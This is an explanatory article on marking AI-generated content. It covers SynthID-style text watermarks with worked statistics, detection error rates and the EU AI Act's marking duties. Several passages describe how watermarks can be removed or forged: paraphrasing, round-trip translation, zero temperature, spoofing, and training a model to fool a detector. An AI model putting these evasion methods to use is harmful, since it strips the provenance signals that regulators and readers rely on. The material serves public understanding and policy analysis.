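# Watermarks that identify one AI generator, the detection of all AI content, and the EU marking rules

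## How AI content is marked and what people want a mark to tell them

Marking AI content means building a machine-readable sign into text, images, audio or video so that software can later recognise the content as the output of an AI model or system (a generator). The mark is either a hidden pattern in the content or a signed note in the file. A label is a visible notice that a publisher or user puts beside the content for human readers. In policy documents, "disclosure" can cover both marks and labels. *AI Watermarking* (2026), a study of such documents, found that the term often means any process of indicating AI use, but that in one bill before the US Congress it means users declaring their own AI content.

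Suppose a reader emails a news editor a photograph of a flooded street and pastes a 90-word paragraph about the flood into the message. The editor asks whether AI made them. The editor could be asking whether a particular generator, such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, made them, or whether any AI did.

Asking whether AI made something means asking whether generator A made it, or generator B, or any other generator in existence. One yes is enough to answer the question, but a no for Claude leaves every other generator possible, including ones the editor has never heard of. Even the no for Claude is uncertain, because people can remove or blur a mark.

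Anthropic explains in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that its detection method can only estimate how likely it is that Claude wrote part of a text. It cannot confirm that a human wrote the text, or recognise the work of another AI, even one with its own watermark. This is per-generator detection, whereas universal detection would identify AI text whichever AI was involved.

### Which question people are asking

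As far as surveys can show, people mostly want to know whether content was made by AI at all, rather than whether it came from a particular company's generator. In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) asked Americans how important it was to be able to tell whether pictures, video and text were "made by artificial intelligence (AI) or made by people". Kennedy, Yam and colleagues reported that 76% called this extremely or very important, and that 53% had little or no confidence in their own ability to do it. Pew did not offer the narrower question about a particular company's generator as an alternative, so the result cannot show that people would reject it.

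When people are suspicious of an image or video, they check whether AI made it, not which company's model did. *Can You Identify AI Content?* (O'Rourke, 2026) reports a CNET survey of American adults who use social media. To check images and videos, 60% look for visual flaws such as distorted hands or misplaced shadows, 30% look for an AI label, and 25% search for the item elsewhere online. Only 5% use a deepfake detection tool.

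Checking whether one particular generator made the content is useful too. Anthropic gives some businesses access to its text detector because they must check the marks on their own Claude output to meet legal duties, according to its help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Microsoft's report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) mentions that such a check can also help refute a claim that a company's own system produced an image.

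Neither question concerns truth or authorship, although people often treat the answers as if they did. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) criticises this confusion. A watermark links content to a model, but someone turns that link into an "AI-generated" label, as if the model were the author. Readers then take the label as evidence about accuracy. The flood paragraph could be an honest account that a resident wrote in Portuguese and had Claude translate. Anthropic confirms that translations carry its watermark, since Claude chooses every word. An editor who concluded from a correctly detected watermark that AI had invented the flood would be wrong.

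### The people, the key and the detector

Much of the vocabulary comes from the EU's AI Act, which defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system for professional purposes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of a media outlet whose editors use AI to help write published coverage. The outlet is the deployer, and its individual journalists are not. An editor who only receives someone else's AI image is neither provider nor deployer. A company that modifies another firm's system and puts it into service under its own name also becomes a provider, so related systems can reach the public under several names.

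A detector is software that checks content for a mark or other traces of AI. To find a watermark, it normally needs the key, the secret value that determines the watermark's pattern. A false positive occurs when a detector reports a mark in content that has none. If a newsroom ran a detector with a 1% false-positive rate on 1,000 unmarked letters, it would wrongly flag about ten of them and put their writers under false suspicion.

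Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers set by training) and run the model on their own machine, where no company controls the output and the user can leave out any marking step. *Media Integrity and Authentication* assumes that malicious content from open-source models will carry no marks.

### Four ways of getting an answer

*If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) divides detection methods by whether they need the cooperation of whoever built the AI. Signed metadata, watermarks and the provider's own records all need it, but forensic detection does not.

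The editor would sensibly check the photograph for signed metadata first, because reading it requires no secret. The provider's system attaches a note to the file recording that AI made or altered the content, and signs it cryptographically. Other software can use the signature to verify who issued the note and whether anyone has since tampered with the signed content. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and any tool that supports it can read a note from any company that uses it. Camera makers also use it to record where a picture came from. Because the note is separate from the picture itself, re-saving the file, converting it or taking a screenshot can remove the note without changing how the image looks. A photograph without a note may therefore have come from an ordinary camera, or it may be a screenshot of an AI-generated image.

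A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the content. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes watermarks made from slight biases in word choice, subtle patterns in an image's pixels, and similar patterns in sound waves. Claude can often choose between words that work equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey", and the key is used to settle these choices in a pattern that a detector can later recognise. Only someone who has the key, or can use a detector that has it, can check for the watermark. The result is a statistical measure of how unlikely the pattern would be in unmarked content.

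Text watermarks survive copying, pasting and some light editing, but heavy paraphrasing can destroy them, and a complete rewrite does. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains that watermarks also depend on entropy, roughly the amount of free choice the generator has. Images, audio and video have plenty, text has less, and computer code usually has less than a story. In Anthropic's example, only one word fits after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", so that word can't carry a watermark. The editor's photograph could therefore hold a much stronger watermark than the paragraph.

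Providers can also keep a record of the content without altering it. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), the EU's voluntary code for complying with its marking rules (the Code), distinguishes two kinds of record. A log is a word-for-word copy, usually of text. A fingerprint is a condensed description of an image or recording that still matches after some alteration. In both cases, the editor has to submit the item to the provider, or to someone with access to its records, to check for a match. A word-for-word lookup fails if the text has been rewritten, and no lookup works once the provider deletes the record. But privacy requires deletion, since a complete log contains everything the system has written for its users. The Code therefore treats such records as an optional supplement that is insufficient alone, and requires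 providers that keep them to limit how long they do so. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's researchers advise showing possible fingerprint matches only to forensic specialists and leaving them out of public checking tools.

Forensic detection examines the content alone, without relying on a mark or record. Software such as Pangram looks for patterns common in AI prose; Anthropic mentions frequent use of the construction "this isn't X, it's Y". Image detectors look for similar statistical traces. Anyone with the software can use it on the output of any generator, so forensic detection is the only one of the four methods that directly addresses the broad question.

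Detecting all AI content is also the least dependable approach. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* treats detection as a statistical test of whether an item came from the distribution of human-written text and natural images or from the distribution of AI output. The test can succeed only to the extent that the two distributions differ, and the differences shrink as developers make AI output more like human text and natural images. Someone who wants to escape detection can speed this up by training a model to score well on a known detector, or by adding small disturbances to a finished image.

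In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Microsoft's researchers speculate that their image and video detectors might reach about 95% accuracy if the generator is known and nobody has tried to fool the detector. This estimate does not cover models that the detector's makers have never seen, so detection still depends partly on which generator made the content. Off-the-shelf image detectors do significantly worse. Bontcheva and colleagues judged in June 2026 that forensic detection was not yet mature enough to meet the EU's quality requirements.

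### Why a pasted paragraph can carry only a watermark

A PDF, a Word document or an image file can hold metadata alongside its content. The paragraph in the editor's email is free-form text with no file around it to hold metadata. The words may have come from a document with valid signed metadata, but copying them out leaves the metadata behind. Any mark in the paragraph must therefore be in the choice of words, which means a watermark. A provider could still hold a log of the paragraph, and a forensic detector could still examine it, but neither method puts a mark in the text.

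The Code generally asks providers for two layers of marking, signed metadata and a watermark, on images, audio, video and text inside files. For free-form text, it accepts the watermark alone. It exempts text shorter than 200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) because watermarks in such short text often fail to reach even basic reliability. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, puts the threshold at roughly 150 words. The editor's paragraph has 90 words, so it could come from a provider that fully complies with the Code and still contain no mark.

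### What changed in August 2026

Until summer 2026, the leading AI companies had marked content largely voluntarily. On 2 August, Article 50 of the AI Act began requiring providers of new generative systems in the EU to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable. The European Commission counted about 190 organisations that had signed the Code by the end of July. Anthropic, one of the signatories, said in mid-August that future Claude models would watermark their text worldwide because it had no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. Some critics objected that steering word choice must make the writing worse. Uuk reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the Code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. The more lasting effect for editors may be having to check for watermarks in more places. Anthropic expects the other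 large developers that signed to introduce their own watermarks, and each company's watermark has a different key. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, says fact-checkers therefore upload an image by hand to one provider's system, then to the next.

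## What one generator's watermark proves

Google and Anthropic watermark text with the same basic method, SynthID-Text, but they do not share a key, so a detector for Gemini's watermark would not detect a watermark in text from Claude. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) described the method for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. Anthropic calls Claude's watermark a version of it.

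### Aaronson's proposal of 2022

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then draws the next token at random, weighted by those probabilities. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (November 2022), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed hiding a signal in that draw by replacing the random numbers with pseudorandom ones. These look random to anyone without the key, but whoever holds the key can calculate them again.

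In the simplest case, the model assigns several tokens the same probability. A secret function, g, gives each of them a number, and the software picks the token with the highest number. The choice between good words looks arbitrary to a reader, but OpenAI could later add up the values of g over the whole text and find a total far too high to be an accident.

The scheme was meant from the start to identify one generator. Aaronson wanted OpenAI to be able to show that a text came from its own model, GPT, which would make it harder to pass GPT's work off as a person's. His colleague Hendrik Kirchner built a prototype, and a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal. OpenAI never released it. In his August 2026 blog post *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson recalls that OpenAI's leaders worried mostly about customers leaving for a competitor without a watermark. He writes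 that Google's method builds on his and that Anthropic's builds on Google's. Anthropic also credits his proposal as the origin of this family of watermarks.

### How SynthID-Text chooses a token

In Anthropic's example of "overcast" and "grey", a model has written "The weather today was cold and" and gives each word a probability of 50%. (A real distribution would include many more words, and some words take up more than one token.) Without a watermark, the model would pick one at random. SynthID-Text chooses between them in three steps.

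First, the software runs the key and the most recent tokens through a hash function to make a seed, the number from which the pseudorandom calculation starts. Dathathri and colleagues used the last four tokens in their experiments. A hash function always gives the same result for the same input and an unrelated result if any of the input changes. The words "today was cold and" therefore produce the same seed every time until the key changes.

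The software then uses the seed to give every token in the vocabulary a g-value, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance. After "today was cold and", the word "overcast" might get a 1 and "grey" a 0. After a different four words the values could be reversed, so over a whole text the key gives neither word an advantage.

The last step is a tournament. The software draws a set of candidates from the model's next-token distribution, so a likely token can appear several times, while an absurd one such as "sugary" rarely does. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the candidate with the higher g-value advances, and the software breaks ties at random. Each round, or layer, uses a fresh set of g-values. Three layers need eight candidates, and the winner of the third becomes the next token.

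Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 layers. Running the full tournament would require drawing more than a billion candidates for every token, but software can directly calculate each possible token's probability of winning. On one of Google's smaller models, a 30-layer tournament added 0.57% to the time needed for each token.

If the same four tokens come up again in a response, the software skips the watermark and makes an ordinary random draw. Otherwise the same bias would apply every time those tokens appeared, which can make a model get stuck repeating itself.

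The watermark doesn't have to make the writing worse. Each token is as likely to get a 1 as a 0, so its gains in probability under some seeds are offset by losses under others. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the theorem that, when each match has two candidates, the average probability of every token stays exactly as the model set it, however many layers there are. Google also tested the watermark on live Gemini traffic. Across nearly 20 million responses, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed between marked and unmarked text by 0.01% and 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Matches with three or more candidates would produce a stronger mark but lower the quality of the text somewhat.

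To check a text, the detector recalculates the seed for each token from the key and the four preceding tokens, finds that token's g-values, and averages the g-values across the text. Text unrelated to the key should average about 1/2, because each g-value is effectively a coin toss. Watermarked text should average more, because tokens with a g-value of 1 tended to win their matches. The detector needs neither the model nor the user's prompt, so it can still score three paragraphs copied from a long answer.

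### A worked example with one layer

The strength of the mark depends on how much choice the model had. For a single layer with two candidates, let C be the probability that both candidates are the same token, which is the sum of the squared token probabilities. If "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of 50%, C = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5.

If both candidates are the same token, there is nothing for the tournament to decide, and the winner's g-value averages 1/2. If they are different tokens, the winner has a g-value of 0 only when both candidates do. That happens a quarter of the time, so the winner's g-value averages 3/4. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives:

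expected g = C × 1/2 + (1 − C) × 3/4 = 1/2 + (1 − C)/4

The same answer follows from a formula in *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026). A token that starts with probability p wins the match with probability p × (1 + g − r), where g is its g-value and r is the combined probability of all tokens with a g-value of 1. If "overcast" and "grey" each start at 50% and only "overcast" has a g-value of 1, then r is 0.5. The watermark raises the probability of "overcast" to 75%, but "grey" still wins 25% of the time.

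In a text of 400 tokens (roughly 300 words) where the model had two equally likely choices for each token, the expected g-value is 1/2 + 0.5/4 = 0.625, so the detector should find about 250 ones. Unmarked text would average 200, with a standard deviation of 10 (the square root of 400 × 1/2 × 1/2). The marked text is 50 ones, or five standard deviations, above that average (z = 5). About one in three million unmarked texts would score that high.

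If the two choices have probabilities of 99% and 1% instead, C is 0.9802 and the expected g-value is only 0.505. Over 400 tokens, that gives an expected 202 ones, compared with 200 by chance, and a z-score of about 0.2. No detector could tell this text from unmarked writing, even though the software applied the watermark at every token.

In this one-layer example, the expected z is (1 − C)/2 multiplied by the square root of the number of tokens, so four times as much text only doubles the score. If every choice is between two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1%, the expected z reaches 5 only after about 255,000 tokens, the length of two or three novels.

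Most prose falls between these extremes, because grammar or fact largely determines many of the words and leaves a few free choices. If 100 of the 400 tokens were free choices between two words and the other 300 were fully determined, z would average 1.25. About one unmarked text in ten scores that high.

Extra layers provide more evidence per token, but each adds less than the one before. After one layer, "overcast" and "grey" are sometimes at 75% and 25% instead of 50% each, which leaves less choice for the next layer. On average, C rises from 0.5 to 0.5625, and the expected g-value falls from 0.625 in the first layer to 0.609 in the second. With both layers, the detector would find about 494 ones out of 800, and z would rise from 5 to about 6.6. Because later layers add less evidence, *TextSeal* (2026), which compares several watermarks, gives the early layers of SynthID-Text more weight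 when calculating z. Extra layers don't help where C is 1, because the model has only one possible word.

### The same text under another provider's key

Suppose provider A's model wrote the first text, the one with 250 ones, and someone submits it to provider B, which uses SynthID-Text with the same settings but a different key. B's detector computes its seeds from the same preceding words, but the different key makes them unrelated to A's, so each of the 400 tokens gets a 0 or 1 as if by a new coin toss. About 125 of the 250 tokens that had a 1 under A's key also have a 1 under B's, as do about 75 of the other 150. The total is about 200, so z is about 0.

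| Text of 400 tokens | Key used to score it | Expected ones | Expected z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A's model, two equally likely choices each time | A | 250 | 5 |
| Provider A's model, choices at 99% and 1% | A | 202 | 0.2 |
| Provider A's model, two equally likely choices each time | B | 200 | 0 |
| Human writing | A or B | 200 | 0 |

Human writing gets the same score under provider B's key as text from another provider's generator, because neither the human author nor the other generator used that key to choose words. Provider B therefore cannot tell the two apart. Its detector finds no evidence of AI in either, not even weak evidence, and the score doesn't indicate whether another key would reveal a watermark. This kind of watermark can identify text from its own generator, but it can't show whether other text was written by AI.

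Google has published the code for SynthID-Text, including a detector, but this detector can't check text from Gemini because Google doesn't share Gemini's keys. Google told users of its developer forum that the detector works only for models they run themselves with keys they manage. The keys have to stay secret because anyone who had them could produce text with the same mark. The release note, Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024), recommends 20 to 30 randomly generated numbers as the keys for each model. It also says that each set of keys needs a detector trained to recognise it, preferably on at least 10,000 examples.

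A watermark identifies a particular set of keys, which more than one model may use. According to Hugging Face, models that divide text into tokens in the same way can share keys and a detector, and therefore a watermark. A company could use one watermark for all its models. Two companies could also share one, but a positive result would then not show which company's model produced the text.

Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tested whether outsiders without the key can use prompts alone to detect that a model watermarks its text. In the final version of the test, Claude models had to write out a forty-digit number and then pick one of four fruits. The number had nine variants that differed only in the last digit. A watermark seeded by the preceding tokens should make certain fruits more likely after certain last digits, whatever sentence the number appears in.

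Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic listed as watermarked, behaved this way. The share of its favourite fruit varied by 57 percentage points between digits, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that had no text watermark at the time. However, Fable refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than for others. This broke the conditions set in advance, so the planned verdict was inconclusive. An open-weight model with no watermark also shifted by 59 points in the same kind of test.

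The better evidence came in November, after Anthropic had listed the two unmarked models as watermarked. On the same prompts as before, Claude Sonnet 5 now showed a shift close to Fable's, for largely the same digits. Claude Haiku 4.5 still showed nothing, and Desyatirikov could not explain why. The paper concludes that a watermark is the most plausible reason for Fable's pattern, but that only Anthropic's detector can determine whether the responses carry one. The matching patterns also suggest that several Claude models share keys, so a positive result may point to Claude without showing which version. This kind of test can help establish that a model has a watermark, but it needs thousands of replies to artificial prompts, so it can't be used on a single paragraph.

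### How often the detector finds the mark

The worked example gives averages for an idealised text. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) measured what happens with real output. They could not switch the watermark on and off in Claude or Gemini, so in September 2026 they ran Google's published code on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, in the configuration that is supposed to preserve text quality.

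Each model answered 500 open-ended questions three times, once with the watermark and twice without it. One of the unwatermarked answers started from the same random numbers as the watermarked one, and the other started from different random numbers. The researchers used the two unwatermarked answers to see how much ordinary runs differ, and compared the watermark's effect with that difference. They did the same for 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each.

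They then scored each text by its average g-value. At each text length, they set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of the unmarked texts, and measured the true-positive rate, which is the share of watermarked texts it caught.

| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Prose caught at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Prose caught at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| AUROC, prose at full length | 0.78 | 0.82 |
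| AUROC, code at full length | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The detector missed about three in five watermarked texts at 200 tokens, the length at which the EU's code of practice stops exempting text from watermarking. At 400 tokens, it missed more than two in five. Even with a single layer, the idealised text with two equally likely words at every step would pass a 1% threshold about nine times in ten at 200 tokens. The gap roughly indicates how few free choices these models had in ordinary prose.

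AUROC, the measure in the last two rows, is the probability that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so 0.55 and 0.57 mean that the detector could barely separate marked code from unmarked code. The watermarked and unmarked versions were identical in 25% to 31% of the code samples, so no detector could tell them apart. Most of the programs were also short, and on Gemma fewer than 1% reached 200 tokens.

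In the comments under his post, Aaronson expected most code to leave plenty of room for a watermark, since programmers can vary variable names, spacing and the way they solve each small problem. Anthropic says that code generally carries less of a watermark than other text, and that code comments are one place where the mark can still go. The measurements support Anthropic's view for short exercises with a known solution. They don't show whether it holds for a program of several thousand lines, where even a faint signal can build up.

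The watermark did little harm to quality in the same test. An AI judge that compared marked and unmarked prose showed no meaningful preference. Gemma's watermarked code passed its tests as often as its unmarked code, while Llama's pass rate fell by about three percentage points. At least for these two models, detecting the watermark afterwards is a much bigger problem than the damage to code that users warned of in August.

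Nemecek and colleagues tested the public method, not any company's deployed system. Detection rates for Claude or Gemini could be higher, because the researchers scored texts with a plain average, whereas Google's code also includes a trained detector, and some other scoring methods improve detection. But the rates could also be lower. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer possible next words, which leaves fewer choices for a watermark to influence. Training on human feedback can have the same effect. The two open-weight models that Nemecek and colleagues tested are small by the standards of late 2026. An editor shouldn't assume that Anthropic's detector catches 39% of short Claude texts, or that it catches nearly all of them.

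### What a positive result shows

A high score shows that the provider's generator was probably involved. The probability also depends on what share of the tested texts carry the mark, so a 1% false-positive rate does not mean that 99% of the flagged texts carry it.

Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 letters of about 200 tokens, and Claude wrote 100 of them. A detector with a true-positive rate of 39% and a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 39 of Claude's letters and nine of the others, so about four in five flags would be right. If Claude had written only ten of the letters, the detector would flag about four of those and ten of the others, so most flags would be wrong even though the detector's error rates were the same. A newsroom that runs many providers' detectors on the same letters also gets false positives from each one.

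Raising the threshold makes false positives rarer, but the detector then misses more watermarked text. A detector can also label middle scores as uncertain. The one Google released classifies text as watermarked, not watermarked or uncertain.

Even a correct positive doesn't show authorship. Anthropic says that its watermark can't distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". In the worked example, suppose a person wrote half of a 400-token text and Claude chose the other half, with two equally likely words each time. The person's 200 tokens would contain about 100 ones and Claude's would contain about 125, so z would average 2.5. If Claude had instead written all 400 tokens, choosing each time between two words with probabilities of about 85% and 15%, z would also average about 2.5, and the detector couldn't tell the two cases apart from that score.

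Light proofreading is less of a problem. When Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words remain the person's, and Anthropic expects that the few corrections might not be detected. If Claude chose 40 tokens out of 400, z would average no more than 0.5 in the example. The score rises gradually with Claude's share of the words, and no particular score separates editing from writing. A student who asks Claude to smooth out every sentence of an essay could therefore get the same result as one who asks Claude to write it. Nemecek and colleagues found few published error rates for such mixed text. The usual false-positive rate doesn't cover it, because that rate assumes that the text contains no watermark.

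Anthropic says on its help page that a detected mark is "not fully conclusive". The ideas and data in the text may have come from somewhere else, as when Claude translates a person's flood report. Someone may also have changed the text afterward or combined it with other material.

Changing a few words can reverse what a text says without removing its watermark. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* gives an example with a watermark that uses the SynthID tournament. An open-weight model wrote a passage about someone on a beach in their best swimsuit, sunburnt and happy, and then about a revival of tiki bars in Miami. Replacing nine of its 200 words made the swimsuit the worst one, the person unhappy and the revival a decline. The watermark's z-score fell only from 11.29 to 10.63, so a detector would still correctly connect the passage with the model,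 even though the model had written the opposite.

A positive result can also come from a forgery. Dathathri and colleagues list "spoofing" among the weaknesses of such watermarks. A spoofer learns enough about the pattern to put it into text the generator never produced, perhaps to embarrass the company. A high score is therefore much stronger evidence against coincidence than against deliberate imitation.

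### What a negative result leaves open

A low score can mean that a person wrote the text, that another generator did, or that the provider's own generator did but the mark is missing or too weak. The detector can't distinguish between these cases.

The third possibility is more likely than it may seem. In the newsroom with 100 letters from Claude among 1,000, the detector would miss 61 of the 100. It would pass 952 letters, and about 6% of those would be Claude's, compared with 10% before the test. A negative result therefore makes it somewhat less likely that Claude wrote a letter, but shows little else. The chance that another AI wrote it depends on how much AI text carries no readable mark.

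Anthropic gives several reasons why text from Claude may carry no detectable mark, including that the text is short, heavily edited, mixed into other writing, or was produced before Anthropic added the watermark. Desyatirikov recorded that Anthropic's list still showed Claude Sonnet 5 without a text watermark on 23 September 2026. By 8 November, the list showed it with one. Two letters written by the same model two months apart could therefore give different results.

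Anthropic warns that six older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, may not reliably mark their text if the user changes certain sampling settings. These settings, which include temperature, control how freely the software chooses among likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so a watermark of this kind has no choices to influence.

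Editing weakens the watermark gradually. With seeds made from four tokens, changing one token spoils the score at that position and at the next four, because the detector now calculates their seeds from different tokens. Later positions are unaffected. If someone changed every twentieth token of the 400-token text from the worked example, a quarter of the positions would score at chance, and z would fall from 5 to 3.75. The text would still be easy to detect. A paraphrase that changes at least one word in every five removes almost all of the watermark, even if it keeps all the facts and the order of the argument. Aaronson mentions some quick ways to do this, such as translating the text into French and back or having another model reword it.

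The editor's flood paragraph has 90 words, or about 120 tokens. If Claude had written it by choosing between two equally likely words at every step, z would average about 2.7 in the one-layer example, just above a 1% threshold. If only one token in four had been a free choice, z would average about 0.7, which is ordinary for human writing. Place names, times and water levels reduce the number of free choices. If Anthropic's detector found no watermark, the editor would learn very little about whether Claude wrote the paragraph, and nothing about whether Gemini, ChatGPT or a model on somebody's laptop did.

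## What EU law asks of each provider and what it aims to give the public

An editor who gets a negative result from Anthropic's detector still has to consider whether another company's system generated the content. EU law now requires other companies to mark their output too. Under Article 50(2) of the AI Act, providers must ensure that their systems' output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their technical solutions must also be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible".

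The duty to make outputs "detectable as artificially generated" applies to those of "the AI system", which suggests that each provider is responsible only for its own, although the phrase sounds like the newsroom's broader question of whether any AI made the photograph or the paragraph. The Act does not define "detectable" or the four requirements, so most of the detail comes from two documents that the EU published in summer 2026.

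### The Act, the Guidelines and the Code

Only the Act is binding. The European Commission explained how it interprets Article 50 in its guidelines of 20 July (the Guidelines), but the Court of Justice of the EU has the final say on what the Act means. The Code is voluntary and adds no duties to those in the Act. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI, appointed Bontcheva and colleagues as independent experts to write the Code and will review it at least every two years.

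Signing the Code simplifies a provider's dealings with regulators, because the authorities will mainly check whether it has carried out the Code's measures. A provider that hasn't signed must show compliance another way, such as by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and the European Commission warns that such providers may receive more requests for information. Even so, Bontcheva and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though for small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two.

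Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the Commission found the Code adequate on 8 July and that the European AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed the next day. If the Commission had found the Code inadequate, it could have imposed common rules on all providers and deployers.

The Code has 266 signatories, according to a list that the European Commission (2026) updated on 18 November. The section for providers has 103 signatories and the section for deployers has 219, so 56 signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the providers' section, but xAI, Amazon, Apple, Midjourney, ElevenLabs, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. Companies that haven't signed have not committed to the Code's methods, but they must still obey Article 50(2) if they offer generative systems in the EU. Companies that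 sell only marking or detection tools can also sign the providers' section, and Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council are on the list, so the figure of 103 isn't a count of AI developers.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 June | The Commission publishes the final Code |
| 8 and 9 July | The Commission and then the AI Board find the Code adequate |
| 20 July | The Commission publishes the Guidelines |
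| 27 July | An amendment delaying part of Article 50 enters into force |
| 2 August | Article 50 begins to apply |
| 2 December | The delay for older generative systems ends |

The December date comes from a late amendment to the Act, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which adds a paragraph to Article 111. The new paragraph gives providers of generative systems "placed on the market before 2 August 2026" until 2 December to comply with Article 50(2). (The Guidelines describe the delay as also covering systems put into service before August, but the paragraph doesn't mention them.) According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission and the Council had wanted a delay until February 2027 and Parliament only until November 2026, and the negotiators settled on December.

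The delay didn't apply to new systems, or to the labels that publishers must put on some AI content. Providers don't have to mark content generated before 2 August. Text that a chatbot wrote in spring 2026, or that an older chatbot wrote in November, can therefore legally lack a mark.

### Who has to mark

Article 50(2) applies to providers inside and outside the EU if they offer a generative system in the EU or people use its output there. According to the European Commission, foreign providers that don't offer their systems in the EU aren't covered just because some output reaches it in a way they couldn't have foreseen.

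The provider has to mark the system's output whether or not the system is free, and whatever the customer uses it for. This includes homework that a student has a chatbot write and a deepfake that someone makes for a family Christmas card, although neither user has any duties under Article 50.

The Act exempts many free and open-source AI systems from its other rules, but not from Article 50, so a developer who releases a complete image generator under an open licence must mark its pictures. Article 50(2) covers only systems, which are usable products such as chatbots, and not the models inside them, which are trained sets of parameters. The Guidelines encourage but do not require companies that publish a model without a system to build marking into it, and these companies can sign the Code voluntarily. For the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, marking may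 also count towards a separate duty to reduce that risk.

The distinction matters most for open-weight models. If a company builds a chatbot on a downloaded model and offers it in the EU under its own name, it is the provider and must make sure the output carries a mark. But if someone runs the same model for private use, it is hard to identify anyone whom Article 50(2) requires to mark the output.

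Even the provider of a complete open-source system can do little if users switch the marking off. Bontcheva and colleagues require signatories to state in their terms of use or the system's documentation that people must not deliberately remove metadata marks. For open-source releases, signatories need only advise users in the documentation to leave the marks in place.

### What counts as a machine-readable mark

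A mark is machine-readable if software can find and extract it without human help. A visible caption doesn't qualify, although a provider may add one. The Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, mention watermarks, metadata, cryptographic methods, logs and fingerprints as possible techniques. According to the European Commission, a provider may use one technique or several, as long as its marking as a whole meets the four requirements.

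The rule that most content needs both signed metadata and a watermark comes from the Code, not the Act. Bontcheva and colleagues concluded that no single technique yet meets all four requirements for images, audio, video and text in files. Signatories may later use a single technique if they can prove it performs at least as well. They may already do so for free-form text. One technique is also enough for some built-in systems, such as a car's navigation, if technical measures prevent the output from leaving the product.

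A provider can add the mark during or after generation and can use another company's technology, but it remains responsible for the result. The Commission wants marks to concern how the content came about, not who created it, and providers shouldn't process information about the creator for this purpose. A watermark could therefore help the editor establish that Claude wrote the flood paragraph, but not which customer asked for it.

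### Where the law and the watermark cover different text

Article 50(2) is intended to keep people from being misled, so the European Commission excludes content that people aren't meant to interpret or act on. Providers don't have to mark source code, including comments integral to it, or messages between machines that nobody sees. They also don't have to mark very short outputs, such as single words, image captions and button text. Some technical documents that stay within a company are exempt too.

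The Act exempts standard editing and changes that don't substantially alter the user's material. Correcting grammar is exempt, but summarising a text or rewriting it in a way that changes its style, structure and meaning is not. The Commission also lists AI translation as an example of exempt editing. But Claude watermarks its translations, so its English version of the resident's flood report could contain a mark that EU law doesn't require.

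| Text from a watermarked Claude model | Does Article 50(2) require a mark? | Is a watermark likely to be detectable? |
|---|---|---|
| Long article | Yes | Often, unless someone has heavily edited it |
| Long summary of a person's report | Yes | Often |
| Long translation of a person's report | No | Often |
| Person's text with corrected grammar | No | Rarely |
| Computer program | No | Less often than in prose |
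| 90-word paragraph | Yes, but the Code doesn't require a watermark | Rarely |

Providers may still mark output that the exceptions cover. For a chatbot that may translate, summarise and write from scratch in one conversation, marking everything is probably easier than deciding each time whether the law requires a mark. But detecting a mark then doesn't show whether the text is the kind that Article 50(2) requires providers to mark.

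The Guidelines are not entirely consistent about translation. In the part on labels for published text, the Commission gives the example of an AI-translated article that needs no label because a person has reviewed it. This suggests that an unreviewed translation might need a label, even though the AI system's provider doesn't have to mark it.

The Act sets no minimum length, and the editor's 90-word paragraph is longer than the single words and captions that the Guidelines exclude. The 200-token limit comes from the Code, and Bontcheva and colleagues expect it to fall as techniques improve.

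Short text is exempt only from the watermark. If a signatory's chatbot put the same 90 words into a Word document, the provider would still have to attach signed metadata.

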